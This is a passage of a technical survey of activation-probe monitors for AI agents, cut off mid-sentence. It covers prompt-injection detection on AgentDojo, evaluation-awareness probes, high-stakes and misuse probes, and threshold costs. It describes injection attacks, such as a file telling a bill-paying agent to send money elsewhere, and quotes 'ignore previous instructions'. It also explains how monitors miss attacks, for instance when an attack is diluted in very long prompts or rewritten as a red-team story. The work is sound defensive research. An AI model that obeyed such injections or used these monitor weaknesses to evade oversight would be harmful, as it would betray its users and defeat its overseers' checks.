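Kale and Vishwanath built five test cases for each attack. In one example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the agent opens the file containing it. In the *real attack*, the file includes a formatted block, signed with the user's name, with an instruction to send money elsewhere first. The *plain-text attack* contains the same instruction without the formatting. The *clean twin* is the same point in the conversation with nothing inserted. The *harmless look-alike* has the formatted block, but the block contains only a notice that a planning review has moved to Friday. The *harmless instruction* is a sentence meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

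A monitor should flag the first two cases and pass the other three. All five cases occur at the same position in the conversation, so the seven-number classifier loses its main cue. Its AUROC fell to 0.65–0.75 against clean twins, which are still shorter than the attacks, and to 0.59–0.65 against look-alikes.

The attack-free copies come from separate runs of the same user task, so the agent could have acted differently in the two runs even before the injection appeared. Kale and Vishwanath checked this for four models by replaying the attack-free runs with the injection inserted. In 85% to 89% of pairs, the result matched the attacked prompt token for token.

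*InjecGuard* (2024) had already introduced a related test for text filters. It identified words that are more common in injections than in ordinary prompts, then had language models write harmless prompts that used them. An attack-free copy of a conversation is a stricter comparison because it leaves out only the attack.

The standard probes had a median AUROC of 0.87 against the attack-free twins in familiar applications, down from 0.99 in the standard test. That is still well above chance, so the probes had learned something about the injection itself. But at the default threshold of 0.5, they flagged 80% of the twins and nearly all the look-alikes.

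### Adding the missing negatives

These errors follow from the training data, which contained no harmless moment that shared an attack's position and formatting. For each attack that used the formatted block, Kale and Vishwanath added two such matched negatives, its clean twin and a look-alike. They also added the remaining moments of the clean runs, and they added plain-text attacks as positives so that formatting alone would not predict the label. In familiar applications, each model's training set gained roughly 500 twins, 500 look-alikes and 500 plain-text attacks, a small addition to the about 5,000 attacked moments and at least 12,000 negatives it already had.

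The table gives the median percentage of cases flagged at the default threshold. "Seen" means the test used new tasks in the four training applications. "New" means the probe was trained on two applications and tested on the other two.

| Test case | Standard probe, seen | With matched negatives, seen | Standard probe, new | With matched negatives, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks that the agent obeyed | 100 | 99 | 100 | 88 |
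| Plain-text attacks | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |
| Clean twins | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instructions | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |

Kale and Vishwanath had also switched to a more strongly regularized classifier. When trained on the old data, the new classifier still flagged 59% of the twins and 95% of the look-alikes in seen applications, so most of the improvement came from the new data. Neither probe had trained on harmless instructions, but the matched negatives also reduced false alarms on them.

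Each kind of negative example removed a different shortcut. In a separate comparison with the new classifier, adding only twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but the probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the probe still flagged 37% of twins. When Kale and Vishwanath replaced the twins with the same number of clean moments from other positions, the probe still flagged 45% of twins. Developers therefore need harmless examples from the same moments as the attacks, and can't use a random sample of harmless traffic instead.

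Training on matched negatives only partly reduced false alarms in other formats. All the matched negatives in training used the formatted block. When the researchers instead put harmless notices after a "TODO:" or a fake system-message header, the probe flagged 49% of them in applications seen in training, compared with 92% for the same classifier trained without matched negatives.

AgentDojo uses the same attacker account throughout each application, so a probe could take another shortcut by learning to recognize that account's bank number or email address. On new applications, which share none of these accounts, the AUROC against attack-free copies was 0.92 rather than 0.98. Other differences between the applications could also explain that drop.

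### Applications the probes had not seen

In new applications, the probe with matched negatives raised few false alarms but flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks. It was still better than the standard probe at ranking these attacks above their attack-free twins (AUROC 0.85 versus 0.78). Its scores were lower in new applications, so many attacks fell below the 0.5 threshold.

For some models, the probe also did poorly at ranking attacks above clean twins. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, it caught 96% of real attacks on Qwen3-8B but only 31% on Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model from the same family. The standard probe caught 78% and 23%, respectively. Training on three applications instead of two did not solve the problem, since it changed the AUROC against twins by at most 0.04.

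Part of the shortfall on Qwen3.5-9B comes from the choice of layer. Kale and Vishwanath chose layers using only held-out training tasks. Nearly every layer scored close to 1.0 on those tasks, so they picked the near-tied layer closest to the middle of the model. On Qwen3.5-9B, this layer's AUROC on new applications was 0.08 below the best layer's. Choosing the layer from the test results would have hidden this loss, which a developer moving to a new application would also face.

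Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found a similar asymmetry in fifteen text classifiers that screen tool outputs. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with and without injections. Between the two benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.67 for the classifiers' false-positive rates (1 means identical rankings) and 0.28, not statistically significant, for their detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate. One classifier caught 72% of injections on AgentDojo and 15% on τ-bench, while another caught 20% on AgentDojo and 95% on τ-bench.

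The false-alarm rate on ordinary text, however, did not predict the rate on tool outputs. One widely used filter flagged 0.5% of web pages but 30% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs. Since an agent reads several outputs per task, that filter would have interrupted 69% of tasks. A developer can get a useful estimate of false alarms by replaying harmless tasks in a comparable agent, but can't assume that the detection rate will carry over.

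### What each threshold costs

Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many outputs per million each probe would send to a slower second check, assuming that 1% of outputs contain attacks. They compared the default threshold of 0.5 with two others, each set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs, one using outputs from the training applications and the other using outputs from the application under test.

| Setting and threshold | Standard probe: checks | Standard probe: successful attacks caught | Matched negatives: checks | Matched negatives: successful attacks caught |
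|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, default | 315,000 | 100% | 74,000 | 99% |
| Seen, training applications | 20,000 | 79% | 21,000 | 95% |
| Seen, test application | 18,000 | 86% | 31,000 | 94% |
| New, default | 290,000 | 100% | 41,000 | 88% |
| New, training applications | 60,000 | 80% | 37,000 | 82% |
| New, test application | 23,000 | 87% | 21,000 | 74% |

If each check takes one second, the default threshold in seen applications requires about 88 hours of checking per million outputs with the standard probe and 21 hours with matched negatives. Matched negatives help much less at the stricter thresholds, and in the last row the standard probe catches more attacks with about the same number of checks. Most clean twins score below a threshold this strict and most successful attacks score above it, so the shortcut does little harm.

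The twin test is therefore good at exposing a fault, but a developer who chose between these probes by their false alarms at a threshold of 0.5 could pick the one that catches fewer attacks in use. The medians also don't show how much results differed between models. When the threshold from the training applications was used in new applications, the probe with matched negatives was clearly better on two models and clearly worse on two.

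The thresholds did not transfer exactly. A threshold set to flag 1% of normal outputs in the training applications flagged 2% to 11% in new applications with the standard probe, and 1% to 7% with matched negatives. Even within seen applications, a threshold set on half of the user tasks flagged 16% of normal outputs in the other half on Gemma-4-31B, so the sample used to set the threshold must be varied as well as large.

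### Probes that followed the format of a prompt

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, has had the same fault. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) and similar studies trained probes to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. But test prompts tend to look like benchmark questions, while ordinary prompts tend to look like chat.

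*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested whether a probe on Llama-3.1-8B detects evaluations or only their format. Devbunova trained the probe on benchmark questions and real user prompts of similar length, then had another model rewrite user prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as evaluation. Rewriting prompts in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style.

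Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, and it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten prompts. The test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, which weakens this result. The conversational "evaluation" prompts were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, so a probe could recognize them by their style without detecting anything about being tested.

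Test prompts need to match in format even when the training prompts are already matched. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models. However, the test compared benchmark prompts with real chats, so differences in format could account for some of the result.

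The wording of the training prompts can also change a probe's results. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) kept the task text and the evaluation wording fixed on four Qwen models and changed only the wording that signalled ordinary use. Depending on that wording, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from +0.94 to −0.82, so a researcher could conclude either that awareness rises with size or that it falls.

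### Reading an injection and obeying it

Kale and Vishwanath's labels record whether the agent has read an injection, not whether it will obey. A miss is less serious if the agent would have ignored the attack anyway. In new applications, the Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 agent obeyed 25% of the attacks that the probe caught but only 1% of those it missed. The Gemma-4-31B agent obeyed 7% of each group.

Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, tested the two properties separately, calling them exposure and commitment. The main test used 280 AgentDojo workspace cases on Qwen2.5-7B: 40 without an injection, 99 in which the agent read an injection and ignored it, and 141 in which its next tool call was unsafe. Sinha first trained a probe to separate the unsafe cases from all the others. The probe separated ignored injections from clean cases with an AUROC of 1.000, but its AUROC for predicting which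 attacks would succeed was only 0.672. It flagged all 141 unsafe cases before the agent acted, but also all 99 ignored injections.

Sinha then trained probes on attacked cases alone, so that the presence of an injection no longer predicted the label. The AUROC for commitment rose to 0.853. But a text classifier that used word frequencies reached 0.855, so this gain did not depend on access to activations.

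Both scores were also somewhat inflated. The 240 attacked cases combine 40 user tasks with six attacker tasks. With ordinary five-fold cross-validation, on average about four of the five other cases that share a test case's user task are in the training set. A classifier can then learn which user tasks tend to end badly. Grouping the folds by user task keeps all six cases together, so every user task in the test set is new to the classifier.

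| Model | Classifier | AUROC, ungrouped folds | AUROC, folds grouped by user task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Activation probe | 0.853 | 0.795 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Text, weighted word frequencies | 0.855 | 0.780 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Text, naive Bayes | 0.793 | 0.673 |
| Mistral-7B | Activation probe | 0.896 | 0.856 |
| Mistral-7B | Text, weighted word frequencies | 0.945 | 0.806 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Activation probe | 0.912 | 0.905 |
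| OLMo-2-7B | Text, weighted word frequencies | 0.921 | 0.905 |

On Mistral-7B, grouping reverses the ranking of the probe and the text classifier. The drop varies too much between models for a developer to correct ungrouped scores by a standard amount.

Grouping folds by task does not test for other shifts. The Qwen probe that scored 0.795 with grouped folds scored 0.572 on four new attack templates and 0.684 in the travel application. A simpler probe, which compares distances to each class's average activation, scored 0.756 and 0.837 on the same two tests. Sinha acknowledges choosing the simpler probe as the main monitor after seeing these results, which rest on only 33 and 15 unsafe cases.

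Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, grouped all records of each task together, both attacked and attack-free. They trained probes on attack-free runs only to detect incorrect tool calls. On Qwen2.5-14B, the probes' AUROC was 0.695 on new attack-free tasks but 0.431, worse than chance, under an attack that tried to override the system prompt. Using the model's uncertainty about the tokens of its own tool call to detect errors gave an AUROC of 0.758 under the same attack.

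### How common each harmless case is

Matched tests give a false-positive rate for each kind of harmless case, but not the mix of cases in real traffic. If a share $q_k$ of harmless traffic is of kind $k$, and the monitor flags a fraction $f_k$ of that kind, the overall false-positive rate is

$$\text{FPR} = \sum_k q_k f_k.$$

The tests estimate $f_k$, but $q_k$ has to come from real traffic. Kale and Vishwanath calculated how much the share of normal outputs containing harmless instructions could matter in new applications, using the threshold from the training applications. If no normal outputs contained such an instruction, the probe with matched negatives would send 37,000 of every million outputs to the second check, and the standard probe would send 60,000. If half of the normal outputs contained one, the figures would be 94,000 and 202,000.

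Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for almost 4,000 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". They found 27,860 matches, of which 12,075 were real injections. The rest included look-alikes such as tutorials, documentation, source code and news articles about prompt injection. These pages quote attacks without asking the agent to do anything. None of Kale and Vishwanath's five test cases covers them, so a probe could pass every matched test and still flag the security articles that an agent reads.

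The real injections were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million, while Kale and Vishwanath assumed that 10,000 in a million tool outputs contain one. At the lower rate, a monitor that flags 1% of harmless pages would raise more than 1,200 false alarms for every injected page. The rate in an agent's traffic could be much higher, because a keyword search misses unfamiliar wording and attackers can choose pages that agents are likely to visit.

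## Probes trained on synthetic data and tested on real conversations

Labelled examples of the conversations a monitor should catch are scarce, and a company may not be allowed to train on its customers' messages. Developers therefore usually have a language model write the training data. The monitor must then work on text that people wrote, which can differ from the synthetic text in subject, format and length at once.

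### High-stakes probes on six public collections

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag high-stakes conversations, in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as those about medical or investment advice. These conversations need not involve misuse. A flag only means that a more compute-intensive monitor should check the conversation.

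When the researchers asked GPT-4o for examples, the labels could be guessed from a few telltale words. They then had GPT-4o invent pairs of situations with the same subject and the same kind of people, and write a message for each situation. In one pair, a teacher and students either find a chemical plant dumping waste into the sea or lose interest in a composting project. The roughly 8,000 messages vary in tone, length, language and style. Telltale words remain, since a classifier that only counts words still labels 88.9% of the training data correctly. The finished probe flagged a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" with a food delivery, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

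The main probe runs on Llama-3.3-70B, at a layer chosen using synthetic data alone. Its AUROC was above 0.99 on new synthetic messages and averaged 0.916 on six other datasets. At a 1% false-positive rate it caught 43% of high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language-model monitor. Tests within the synthetic data did not predict the weaker results on the other datasets, since probes trained on one language, tone, length or style lost almost no accuracy on the others.

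| Test set | Contents | Test examples | Used in development |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Conversations with an AI assistant, including harmful requests | 2,984 | Yes |
| ToolACE | Tool use by AI agents (synthetic) | 734 | Yes |
| MT Samples | Doctors' transcribed reports | 604 | Yes |
| MTS-Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | Yes |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | No |
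| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful replies | 1,513 | No |

None of these test sets is a sample of a product's traffic. The doctors and patients weren't talking to a language model, and ToolACE was written by one. Only the last two sets, Aya and Mental Health, played no part in development. On Aya, the probes clearly beat every language-model monitor except the one using Llama-3.3-70B, but on Mental Health they did worse than nearly all of the monitors, and McKenzie and colleagues say they don't know why. Similarity to the training data didn't predict performance. Aya's vocabulary is the closest of the six to the synthetic messages, yet the probes' AUROC was lower on Aya (0.90) than on HH-RLHF (0.95).

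The test sets are also less ambiguous than real traffic. GPT-4o rated the stakes of every example from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those rated 4 to 7 and balanced the two classes. A deployed monitor has to score ambiguous requests too. Suppose a fifth of traffic is ambiguous and the rest is clearly low-stakes. A threshold that flags 10% of the ambiguous requests and 1% of the others would flag 2.8% of all traffic. A later audit of the same data examined whether one threshold would work on all six sets.

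Because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, a probe can score well by learning GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. That idea is at least reasonable, since human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of a sample and with each other on 78%. But the text doesn't always show whether the stakes are high. For example, looking up a stock price is routine for a curious user but high-stakes for an agent that supplies a trading firm. The probe missed many cases of this sort in ToolACE.

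### What a few real examples add

McKenzie and colleagues then further trained their synthetic-data probes on examples from the four development sets. As few as 32 examples, half of them high-stakes, improved the average AUROC. With more examples, up to 256, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. Starting from synthetic data still helped with 256 real examples.

The extra examples came from the same collections as the test examples, so the gain shows how much labelled traffic helps a developer who has some, but not how the probe would perform on a collection it has never seen. If one request in 100 is high-stakes, a developer would also have to label about 1,600 random requests to find 16 high-stakes ones. Labelling only the requests that the existing probe flags would be quicker, but it would leave out the cases the probe misses.

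McKenzie and colleagues consider false-positive rates of 20% to 40% acceptable for a first filter. At those rates, the share of traffic needing further checks would be several times what Anthropic's probe escalated in production.

### Whether one kind of data covers another

Kramár and colleagues found that Gemini's misuse probes needed diverse training data to generalize broadly. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, asks whether this holds equally for every concept a probe might detect. The study covers three concepts with 14 test sets: four from McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data, four that test for replies that could harm a person, and six that test whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The instruction failures include refusing needlessly, contradicting a supplied document, and answering the previous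 question again.

In all six instruction sets and three of the four harm sets, each prompt appears with both a good and a bad reply, so a probe that detects only the topic of a conversation scores at chance. The high-stakes sets have no such pairs.

Four language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty trained probes on Gemma 3 27B with between 10 and 590 of them and fitted a curve to the AUROC:

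$$A(n) = L + \frac{U-L}{1+(n/m)^{-k}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training conversations, $L$ is the starting AUROC, $U$ is the level the curve approaches, and $k$ sets its steepness. Checkervarty calls $m$ the half-gain size, the number of conversations at which AUROC has risen by half of $U-L$. With $L=0.60$, $U=0.90$ and $k=1$, a probe with a half-gain size of 20 reaches 0.84 after 80 conversations, while one with a half-gain size of 160 reaches 0.70. The median half-gain size was 22 for high stakes and for harm, and 164 for instruction following.

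To find out why, Checkervarty labelled each training conversation by kind, meaning the test set it imitates. For each test set, three probes then learned from different parts of the data: conversations of that set's own kind, the whole mixture, and the mixture without that kind. Comparing them gives two measures:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{mixture}}}{m_{\text{own kind}}}, \qquad G = \frac{\text{AUROC gain without the own kind}}{\text{AUROC gain with the whole mixture}}.$$

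If the mixture raises AUROC from 0.60 to 0.90 and the mixture without the own kind raises it to 0.80, $G$ is 0.67, meaning the other kinds alone produce two-thirds of the gain. A third measure, the transfer score $T$, is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the other kinds from the same source, so it doesn't require a learning curve.

Checkervarty repeated all this with existing data in place of generated data. The table gives medians.

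| Concept | Training data | $m$, own kind | $m$, mixture | $G$ | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Generated | 7 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| High stakes | Real | 12 | 16 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | Generated | 7 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Harmful reply | Real | 9 | 20 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Instruction following | Generated | 11 | 117 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Instruction following | Real | 17 | 75 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

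"Real" is used loosely here to mean examples from the same sources as the test sets. None of these examples are live traffic, and the sources include the synthetic ToolACE dataset, templated refusals and texts rewritten by language models.

A probe learns any one kind of example quickly, whatever the concept, but how much this helps with other kinds depends on the concept. A probe trained to detect danger in surgical reports does fairly well on chatbot conversations. But one trained on real examples of needless refusal was near chance on every other instruction set, presumably because recognizing a refusal doesn't help it detect a reply that misreports a document. Checkervarty estimates that this lack of coverage explains 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction following and the other concepts on generated data, and 66% on real data.

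### What the transfer score predicts

A developer can calculate $T$ from generated data before a product has any users, and the three concepts rank in the same order on generated and real data. Using the score, a developer would have included every kind of instruction failure in the training data and worried less about covering every kind of high-stakes situation. But with only three concepts, two random rankings would agree one time in six. $T$ also failed to rank the test sets within a concept, so a developer can't use it to identify which kind of conversation needs the most examples.

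Checkervarty turns the score into a rough data budget. With $K$ kinds of conversation, the estimate of $R$ is

$$\hat{R} = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T).$$

If $T$ is 1, the kinds are interchangeable and the mixture needs no more data than a single kind. If $T$ is 0.5, the kinds don't help each other and the mixture needs $K$ times as much. For instruction following, which has six kinds, the real-data score of 0.59 gives 5.1 times as much data, close to the measured median of 4.7. The generated-data score of 0.80 gives 3.0, but the measured figure was 6.3. The generated-data estimate, which a developer can calculate in advance, was therefore too low by a factor of two for the concept that needed the most data.

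The level of $T$ is even less reliable than the order of its scores. From generated to real data, $T$ fell by 0.11 for both high stakes and harm. For instruction following it fell by 0.21, from 0.80, which would lead a developer to expect useful transfer, to 0.59, which is not far above chance. One possible reason is that a single generator wrote all the kinds in each set. Its good and bad replies may differ in a stylistic habit that carries over from kind to kind in generated text but not in real text. The probes trained on generated data scored 0.80 for high stakes, 0.73 for harm and 0.66 for instruction following when Checkervarty tested them on the evaluation sets instead.

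$T$ also does not predict how well the finished probe will perform. The next table shows Checkervarty's results with 590 training conversations, averaged over the four generators. The general prompt gave the generator only the concept, while the detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. The last column shows results for probes trained on the test distributions themselves.

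| Concept | General prompt | Detailed prompt | Trained on test distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 0.89 | 0.89 | at least 0.98 |
| Instruction following | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

With the general prompt, the harm probes did slightly better than the high-stakes probes, despite their lower transfer score. Within the high-stakes data, generated tool-use conversations had a $T$ of 0.98, but AUROC on ToolACE was only 0.82 even with the detailed prompt. Errors in the test labels may partly explain this lower AUROC, since a language model that re-examined contested ToolACE labels rejected about a fifth of them.

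Generating more conversations from the same prompt doesn't close the gap to the last column, because most of the curves have nearly levelled off by then, but a better prompt can. Claude Opus 5 read the files of six test sets and wrote five prompts for each, and probes trained on the resulting data differed by up to 0.23 in AUROC on the same test set. But prompts written by a model that has read the test files can't be used to estimate performance on unseen traffic. Checkervarty also had language models attack the probes and retrained the probes on the successful attacks. This added 0.12 for instruction following when the attackers had a description of the test sets, but it never beat the best set of prompted data for that concept.

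Even the scores in the general-prompt column depend on some real data, because Checkervarty used labelled examples from the same sources as the test sets to decide when to stop training each probe. A developer without such examples would have to use synthetic data to make that decision, and should expect somewhat lower scores.

### Personal data in Rakuten's production messages

Few developers publish comparisons with live traffic. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) is an exception. Goodfire, which specializes in interpreting models' internals, built a detector for names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, so that personal data could be filtered out before any further processing. Goodfire trained the detector only on synthetic messages to avoid using real customers' details. It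 had no access to Rakuten's production data, which would have shown how the synthetic messages differed from real ones.

The detector resembles a white-box monitor, but it uses the activations of a second, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, rather than those of the model that answers the customer. Each message goes through Llama, and a classifier labels every token from the activations. Goodfire compared classifiers that use raw activations with classifiers that use sparse autoencoder features. The comparison also included attention probes of both types and DeBERTa, a small text model fine-tuned for the task.

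Every method was tested on three sets of messages. The first contained new synthetic messages like those in training. The second mixed these with synthetic messages that imitated the format of production data and the rarity of personal details in it. The third contained real production messages, which varied more in format and length and had a different mix of personal details. Including the second set makes it easier to find the cause of a drop in performance. If performance already drops on the second set, the cause is probably format or class balance, which a developer can imitate without seeing any customer's message. If it drops only on the third, the cause is something the synthetic messages didn't imitate.

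Goodfire measured the share of personal details that each method found. A detail counted as found under the strict rule if the method marked exactly the right tokens, and under the lenient rule if it flagged at least half of them as any type of personal data. This share fell considerably less from synthetic to production messages for the sparse-autoencoder classifiers than for the raw-activation classifiers. The sparse-autoencoder classifiers also beat the attention probes. They tied with DeBERTa under the strict rule but did worse under the lenient one. Goodfire shows the size of each drop in charts and gives only the ranking in its text.

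The article also compares its best classifier with prompting the same Llama model to find the personal data. The classifier had an F1 score of 96%, and prompting had 51%. Goodfire doesn't name the test set beside these scores, so they shouldn't be taken as the detector's accuracy in production.

Goodfire is reporting on its own product, and its ranking contradicts most earlier work, in which sparse-autoencoder features did no better than raw activations and often transferred worse. Goodfire says the result was a surprise. It suggests that the shift may have been larger than in earlier studies, and points to the Japanese text, for which Llama 3.1 has little support. On the training distribution, the autoencoder's advantage disappeared when the data were only in English. The notes to Latent Space's later interview with two Goodfire employees, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier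 Lab*, list personal data among the tasks on which these features sometimes do worse than raw activations. A developer choosing between the two methods would need to repeat the comparison on their own traffic.

Goodfire cuts every message into pieces of at most 128 tokens, in training and in use, because probes can have trouble with lengths they haven't seen. This design choice is easier to copy, and it removes the shift in length between training and deployment. It works better for phone numbers, which fit in one piece, than for a harmful request spread over a long conversation. Personal data are also easier to label than deception or misuse, since a reviewer can usually see a phone number in the message itself, and most customers have no reason to disguise theirs.

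### Replacing only the harmless half of a test

Real harmless conversations are easier to collect than real attacks, and testing on them can change a result substantially. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested a jailbreak detector on multi-turn conversations. The detector uses gradients rather than activations. Gradients measure how a model's output would respond to small changes in its weights. The detector's AUROC was above 0.97 with both scoring methods tested when the harmless conversations were synthetic, but about 0.76 with one and 0.74 with the other when they were real conversations from WildChat.

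The threshold transferred worse, flagging 8.74% of the harmless synthetic conversations but 90.85% of the harmless real ones. Resetting it would not restore the probe's lost ability to rank harmful conversations above harmless ones.

WildChat is also a stand-in for a company's traffic, though apparently a much closer one than synthetic data. Anthropic set the thresholds for its text classifiers on WildChat, and their refusal rate on production traffic was off target by less than a factor of three, compared with a factor of ten in the gradient study. But the detectors were different, and Anthropic's classifiers may simply be more robust.

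*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares WildChat with OpenAI's production data as a basis for predicting how often a new model will misbehave after release. For each of three GPT-5 models, the researchers took 100,000 WildChat conversations, had the model write a new final reply to each, and graded the replies. They did the same with recent production conversations, and those predictions were off by a factor of about 1.75. The predictions from WildChat were less accurate, but the researchers call them "surprisingly informative". They see a need for more recent public datasets with more tool use, which developers of agent monitors would also need.

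## Google's cyber-misuse probes for Gemini

Google also tested its Gemini probes largely on synthetic attacks, but it combined the attacks with real harmless traffic and designed each test set to imitate a change it expected in production. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the results in January 2026, in the most detailed account so far of preparing a misuse probe for a product. The probes use activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble legitimate security work and somewhat resemble ordinary programming.

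A probe that worked well on short prompts missed nearly nine in ten attacks in very long ones. Pooling its token scores differently fixed most of the problem.

### Which data the probes had seen

The researchers measured nine error rates, four on harmless prompts and five on attacks. All nine test sets use new prompts, but they had trained the probes on some of the same types of prompt.

| Test set | Where the prompts come from | Type in training data | Type in validation data |
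|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, ordinary short prompts | Mostly user traffic and Gemini training data | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless, short security questions | Chosen by security experts | Yes | No |
| Harmless, multi-turn security conversations | Synthetic | Yes | No |
| Harmless, long prompts | Real coding requests padded with code | No | No |
| Attacks, short | Chosen by security experts | Yes | Yes |
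| Attacks, multi-turn | Synthetic | Yes | No |
| Attacks, long | Short attacks padded with code | No | No |
| Attacks, known jailbreaks | Short attacks altered by fixed rules | No | No |
| Attacks, red-team rewrites | Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro turned into stories | No | No |

The ordinary traffic used for training comes from one Google product that uses Gemini, and the ordinary traffic used for validation and testing comes from another. Within the second product, the researchers used only non-coding prompts for validation and only coding prompts for the test. The test therefore shows how well the probe's weights transfer to a new product, but not how well the threshold does, because the researchers set the threshold on traffic from that same product. This is fairly realistic, since an operator can collect harmless traffic soon after launch, but it doesn't show how well an old threshold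 would work on a third product.

To build the long harmless prompts, the researchers took coding requests from the short test set and had Gemini recall GitHub repositories with related content. They added code from these repositories until the prompts neared Gemini's limit, averaging over 900,000 tokens. They padded the attacks in a similar way, placing the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository, so a probe can't separate harmful from harmless prompts by length. Any rise in false alarms from short to long coding prompts is probably due to the padding.

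They also removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because the underlying short requests were in the training data. Otherwise, a probe could have passed the test by recognizing familiar requests. According to the main description of the data, long prompts were reserved for the final test, but a list of sample sizes includes 429 long attacks and 202 long harmless prompts for validation. If the researchers used those to set thresholds, the long-prompt test was easier than it appears.

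### A threshold dominated by harmless traffic

The researchers chose each probe's threshold to minimize a weighted average of error rates,

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $e_i$ is the error rate on dataset $i$. The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The same average over the nine test sets is the probe's overall score.

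According to the main description, the validation data contain only ordinary short prompts and short attacks. For the threshold, the formula then reduces to

$$\frac{50\,\text{FPR}+5\,\text{FNR}}{55},$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate and FNR is the share of attacks missed. Raising the threshold to cut the false-positive rate from 0.7% to 0.2% is worthwhile as long as the share of missed attacks rises by less than five points. The weight of 2 plays no part in setting the threshold, because there are no security questions to apply it to.

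The weights apply to rates rather than to numbers of requests. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, one missed attack still counts about 100 times as much as one false alarm, even though the false-positive rate has ten times the weight.

Kramár and colleagues raised the weight on missed attacks from 1 to 5 because their probes were missing too many, and they published both sets of results. For the probe they selected, the change raised the false-alarm rate on ordinary short prompts from 0.21% to 0.7%. It cut the miss rate from 10.0% to 3.0% on long attacks and from 69.6% to 42.5% on red-team rewrites. A developer comparing probes from different companies would need to know how each company made this trade-off.

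With weights like these, a classifier can score well overall despite a serious failure. Under the original weights, a plain attention probe ranked third of 15 classifiers even though it missed 92% of long attacks. It scored well because it flagged only 0.08% of ordinary short prompts and none of the long harmless ones.

The published overall scores also don't match the published error rates. If both sets of ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, the formula gives about 4.2% for the selected probe, but the reported score is 2.64%. The calculation may have included datasets or weights missing from the results table. Comparing probes by their separate error rates is therefore safer.

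### Why attacks disappear in long prompts

The attention probe trained on short prompts missed 87.9% of long attacks under the final weights. With long prompts added to its training data, the same architecture missed 1.3%. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect these attacks, and the first probe failed because of how it combined the tokens.

Unlike a plain average, attention pooling can give harmful tokens extra weight. But the weights must still sum to 1 over the whole prompt, so enough harmless text will dilute the harmful passage anyway. Suppose a prompt has $n$ tokens, of which $h$ are harmful, and the harmful tokens' attention scores are higher than the others' by $\Delta$. Their share of the total weight is

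$$\frac{h e^{\Delta}}{h e^{\Delta}+n-h}.$$

With $h=50$ and $\Delta=5$, the harmful tokens get 89% of the weight in a 1,000-token prompt but 0.8% in a 900,000-token prompt. If harmful tokens score +8 and the others −2, the pooled score falls from 6.9 to −1.9. The harmful tokens would need a $\Delta$ of 9.8 to keep half the weight in the long prompt, and training a probe on short prompts does little to produce such a large difference.

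When a probe scores a prompt by its highest-scoring token, longer prompts are more likely to raise false alarms. Suppose each harmless token independently has a one-in-ten-million chance of exceeding the threshold. A 1,000-token prompt then raises a false alarm 0.01% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 8.6% of the time. The researchers saw the same pattern with MultiMax, a probe that sums the maximums of several trained scores. It flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.3% of short ones, though it missed only 0.4% of long attacks.

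The probe they selected averages over short windows and then takes the maximum. For the ten tokens ending at position $t$, it computes

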